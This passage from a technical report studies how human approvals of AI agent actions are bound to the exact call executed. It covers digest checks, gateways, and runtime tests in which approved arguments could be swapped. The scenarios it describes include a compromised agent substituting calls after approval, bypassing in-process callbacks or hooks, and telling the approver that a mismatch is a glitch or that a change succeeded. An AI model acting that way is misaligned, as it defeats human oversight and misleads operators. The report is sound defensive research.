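If an agent sends the identifier with a changed call, ASU refuses the request. This is safer than ignoring the new arguments and running the stored ones, because the agent may have changed the call for a good reason. Suppose it notices after the approval that the migration deletes a column the website still uses, and resubmits the command without that step. An executor that ignored the change would delete the column, while the agent reported that the column had been kept.

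A more permissive rule is to accept a difference if the executor can show that it doesn't broaden the action, as EffectGuard does. For the shop's tools, the rules might be:

```
tool, template, sender    must be equal
recipients                new list ⊆ approved list
amount_cents              new amount ≤ approved amount
```

This avoids a new prompt when a customer leaves the mailing list. The operator must set the rules in advance. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft and work in progress, allows an executor to round, rename or convert an important field only under a deterministic rule that the party relying on the approval has chosen. An agent's assurance that two actions are equivalent doesn't count.

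A smaller action isn't always safer. Leaving `--dry-run` out of a command makes it shorter but turns a trial run into a real change. A safety recall sent to 39 of 40 customers leaves one person with a dangerous product. Tolerating differences between the approved and actual action therefore suits only fields for which someone who knows the tool has worked out what counts as a smaller action.

Canonicalization also lets some differences through, though less visibly. *Faramesh* gives a request to "deploy" to "prod" and a request to "release" to "production" the same hash, and its sample trace drops a trailing space from the text of an email. Dropping the space is harmless in an email, but in OpenClaw, trimming spaces let one program stand in for another. An auditor has to read a system's canonicalization rules as well as its mismatch policy to find out which differences it accepts.

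A sensible default for the shop is to run the stored manifest, but refuse if anything else it covers has changed. The shop can then allow a few fields to change, such as a newsletter's recipients.

### The check in six steps

The seven steps at the start of this report left out most of what can go wrong at execution. A fuller check by the executor looks like this:

1. Load the approval by its identifier from storage that the agent can't write to. Check its signature or MAC, its expiry and that the answer was yes.
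2. Refuse if the approval has no digest, or if its digest comes from an unknown hash function or an unknown version of the canonicalization rules.
3. Rebuild the manifest from what is about to run, including the current values of everything outside the call that the manifest covers.
4. Canonicalize and hash the manifest, and compare the whole digest with the approved one. Refuse if they differ.
5. Mark the approval as used in one atomic step, so that no other process can use it between the check and the change. Refuse if another process got there first.
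6. Execute from the same object that went into the hash, without parsing the request or looking anything up again.

A single database command can do the comparison and mark the approval as used:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET    state = 'used'
WHERE  id = 'a-73'
AND    state = 'approved'
AND    digest = :digest_just_computed
AND    expires_at > now();
```

The executor proceeds only if the database reports that it changed one row. When two copies of the executor send the command at once, only one of them changes the row. An approval with a NULL digest never passes, because in SQL a comparison with NULL is never true.

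The command marks approval `a-73` as used, not the digest. *Faramesh* marks the action's hash as used unless a policy allows repeats, so if Dana approved two identical refunds, the second would run only under such a policy. Giving each request its own identifier in the manifest would also let the second refund run.

Common mistakes each leave out one of the steps:

| Mistake | Step left out | What can go wrong |
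|---|---|---|
| The code compares digests only when the approval contains one | 2 | An approval without a digest covers any action |
| The executor accepts a digest from the agent | 3 | The agent sends the approved digest with a different call |
| The executor hashes the original request again, not the current files and settings | 3 | An edited script runs |
| A mismatch only writes a warning to the log | 4 | The changed action runs |
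| The executor marks the approval as used after the action finishes | 5 | Two simultaneous retries both run |
| Another component changes the arguments after the comparison | 6 | The tool receives something nobody approved |

Because the fifth step comes before execution, a crash can use up an approval before anything runs. *Agenra* accepts this and leaves a permit used when its tool fails. Schrock also requires the executor to save a record of the intended action before sending anything. If the executor restarts and finds such a record without a result, it must treat the outcome as uncertain and can't simply try again.

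Designs differ on whether a failed comparison also uses up the approval. In SUDP it does, but under Schrock's rules for one-time challenges, the executor refuses a response that is malformed or belongs to another challenge and keeps the challenge valid. Keeping the approval seems better for a plain mismatch, because otherwise anyone who can send bad requests can destroy good approvals. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker, since only the approved action can match.

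### How ASU and TYPO3 handle a mismatch

If a resubmission has a different digest, ASU's gateway runs nothing and returns HTTP status 409 (Conflict) with the message `effect_mismatch`.

In nr-llm, TYPO3's agent extension, the relevant mismatch arises earlier, between the calls an operator saw and the calls pending when the operator clicks. The extension pauses an agent's run with one or more pending calls, and the operator's decision includes a digest of the calls shown on the page. The digest leaves out the conversation and various counters because they change every round and would make every decision look out of date.

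Two operators can have the same request open. When the first approves it, the run continues and may pause again with a different call. If the second then clicks "approve" on the old page, the click arrives while the new call is waiting. The earlier code compared the digest before it claimed the run, so it could check the old call and execute the new one. Under TYPO3's *ADR-132*, the extension claims the run first, so that no other process can work on it, then loads the pending calls and uses that copy for both the comparison and the execution.

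The extension treats a missing digest and a wrong one alike, since neither confirms what the operator reviewed. It refuses the decision and returns the run to waiting so the operator can review the current calls. If it can't return the run to waiting, it ends the run, because a run that looks active but has no process working on it would be invisible to operators and to the cleanup job.

A denial must also carry the right digest, since rejecting an unseen action is a mistake too. The extension is more lenient when it can't save the record of a decision. It still blocks approval of calls that write data, and it treats unknown tools as writing. But a denial takes effect, because it executes nothing and ignoring it would leave a dangerous call open to approval. A call that only reads data goes ahead with an error in the log, so that a storage fault doesn't stop harmless work.

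These details date from August 2026. TYPO3's documentation for version 0.28 includes the record, but Netresearch had reached version 0.55.2 by 2 December, so the current code may differ. By then, the number of tools that can write data had grown to 23. All are off by default, and every call to one pauses for approval.

### Where the check can sit

The simplest place for the check is a callback, a function that the agent's own process runs before using a tool. A callback needs no extra server and can stop a model that can only propose tool calls, but an agent that has taken control of its own process can skip the callback or answer the approval request itself. Kodathala and colleagues therefore count every in-process callback as within the agent's reach, however well it compares arguments.

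A hook before dispatch belongs to the framework that runs the agent, so one rule can cover many tools. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points at which software can evaluate a policy, and the host program then allows the action, warns, denies it or escalates it. Microsoft (2026) describes middleware in its Agent Framework that can transform an agent's behavior as well as intercept it. The hook that compares digests therefore has to run last, because if a later hook changes the arguments, the tool receives arguments that nobody checked. A hook also runs only on calls that go through the framework, so a script that the agent starts in a shell can contact a service without triggering it.

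A gateway that holds the credentials closes that route. If only the gateway has the database password, the agent's script can reach the database server but can't log in. ASU's default mode and *aiAuthZ* both work this way. The shop has to find and remove every other copy of the password, including any in old configuration files. When the gateway is down, nothing that needs its credentials can run.

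The resource can also do the check itself, as the database service would in ASU's token mode. This protects against forgotten passwords as well, provided the service requires a token from everyone. But the shop can't make its bank or email provider adopt such tokens, and a service that runs on several machines needs shared storage to ensure each token works only once.

The shop could use tokens for its own database. A gateway that holds the only credentials is the best available option for most outside services. Callbacks and hooks are still useful for catching a model's unintentional mistakes before a request reaches the gateway.

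### Leaving no way around the check

*Faramesh* makes the most insistent case that such a boundary has to be impossible to bypass. It states the requirement as a condition:

```
action A executes   if and only if   B(A, P, S) = PERMIT
```

B is the boundary's decision, P the policy and S the current state of the system. The other possible decisions are to deny the action or defer it, for example until a person answers. The condition must hold for every interface through which software can change something outside the agent. A log records an action too late to stop it, a filter on the model's output can't refuse a call that has already left the agent, and a list of who may use a tool doesn't restrict what they do with it. According to *Faramesh*, none of these can replace a decision at the moment of execution.

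In this scheme, a human approval becomes part of S, and the boundary then decides again whether to release the action. If the shop bans migrations during a sale that starts after Dana's approval, the boundary denies the action. This second decision is a useful addition to the six steps because the digest would still match.

The argument is sound, but *Faramesh* largely assumes the property it argues for. It assumes that the boundary sits on every path and that executors obey it, and it treats executors that don't obey as out of scope. One of its deployment options runs the boundary inside the agent's own process, which the paper notes relies on the integrity of the host. If the agent is compromised, that option has the same weakness as a callback.

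The tests in *Faramesh* also leave the question open. *Faramesh* reports that an executor rejected all 10,000 direct calls that lacked a permit, and another 10,000 sent through a different client library. The test used one workstation and an executor built to require permits. The preprint also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, where coverage is reduced by executions without a valid permit. Taken literally, this means a few actions ran without a valid permit, which is hard to reconcile with the reported zero successful bypasses. The preprint attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests.

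Schrock's draft requires anyone who deploys a boundary to document every path around it, including administrator consoles, emergency access and alternative protocols. They may claim complete coverage only if the protected system rejects those paths or checks them equally well. For the shop, the list might begin with the database administrator's login.

Comparing digests after the migration has run is much weaker, because an auditor who finds a mismatch can investigate it but can't prevent the migration. Toraman's *NOA Action Digest* lets an auditor connect an approval to later records, but expressly doesn't claim that the approved action was the one performed.

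### What the approver should see

After a refusal, Dana first needs to know that nothing ran. She then needs the difference, which trusted code can compute by comparing the two manifests field by field. Showing her two digests would be useless. For the database host, assuming the shop's executor refuses instead of supplying the recorded value, the message might be:

```
NOT RUN: this action changed after you approved it

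             You approved             Now
DB_HOST      db-test.shop.internal    db-live.shop.internal

No other field changed.        [Review as a new request]
```

The button should open a complete new card. A list of changes helps Dana see why she has to approve again, but she approved the other fields, such as a migration that deletes old rows, for a test server and may judge them differently for a live one. The new approval must cover the whole manifest and have its own identifier and expiry.

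Dana shouldn't be asked to deal with every mismatch. If the two manifests contain the same values and differ only in formatting, she can't fix the problem by approving the action again. The software should still refuse the action, but it should report a fault to its developers. If the agent keeps submitting a changed recipient under an old approval, the software should alert the operator to a possible attack.

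The agent also needs a response, or it may report that the migration succeeded. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a structured refusal that includes the approver's reasons, which help an uncompromised agent choose a better action and which it can pass on to the user. But Dana should get her explanation from the executor, because a compromised agent could describe the mismatch as a routine glitch and urge her to approve again.

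### ASU's trials

In the substitution trials from the first section, changing the arguments after approval always worked against unbound approvals and never against bound ones. Kodathala and colleagues found that it also worked every time against one-time codes, since such a code can authorize any call. They ran 20 trials for each combination of attack and design, using the simulated approver that sometimes overlooks changes.

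Alone, 20 failures in 20 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The stronger evidence is that the comparison is deterministic and the Tamarin proof covers the design. The trials add some assurance that the code follows the design in the cases tested.

The gateway also has to let legitimate work through. Every design with binding completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks without a false block, with between 0.3 and 1.6 prompts per task depending on the task group. However, these runs replayed the benchmark's reference calls, so no model could reword a call between approval and execution. The rate of false mismatches with a live model is unknown.

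Speed isn't an obstacle either. ASU's gateway adds the few milliseconds reported earlier, and its policy decision takes 36 microseconds. *Faramesh* reports a median decision time of 2.2 milliseconds, though one in twenty decisions took more than 9.6 milliseconds.

### What agent runtimes did with a changed action

Most developers use the pause that their agent runtime provides instead of building a gateway, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether somebody could change an action during that pause. They replaced the language model with fixed responses to make the tests repeatable. A runtime passed if neither a party that could resume the run nor one that could edit its stored state could substitute another action. It got a partial result if only the party that could edit the stored state could do so. Edits that an approver made to the arguments before approving didn't count as failures.

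They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one was partial and four failed:

| Runtime | Version | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Pass | It rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
| AutoGen, code approval | 0.7.5 | Pass | It ran exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Pass | The arguments stayed on the server |
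| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partial | It resisted five mismatched confirmations, but not an edit to the session store |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Fail | It took the arguments from a message history that the caller supplied |
| CrewAI, hook before a tool call | 1.15.27 | Fail, low severity | A later hook could change approved arguments |

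Passing the binding test does not rule out other approval failures. MCP protected the arguments, but its server could still show the user a false description of them, as the display tests showed. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed the binding test, but an approval could be used twice if someone restored the run to an earlier state. LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI had the same problem. The record of used approvals should therefore be stored outside the run's state, so that restoring the run can't erase it.

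The failures occur in each runtime's standard approval feature, and a careful developer can compensate for them. Kodathala and colleagues suggest storing approvals with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a run. In LangGraph, for example, the shop could keep the approved digest in its own database and have the tool perform the six steps before acting.

The version numbers matter because these projects change quickly. Arun Kumar's earlier preprint, *Loopjacking*, reported the substitution in Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues also found it in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. Version 3.1.3 fixed a related flaw that let the same approval run a call twice, but a call could still run twice if the run's state was restored.

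Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor aren't in the table because the team wrote but didn't run test procedures for them. OpenClaw isn't among the eight either, since the team only read its code. The test programs are public, so a developer can run them against the installed version of a runtime instead of relying on results from October 2026.
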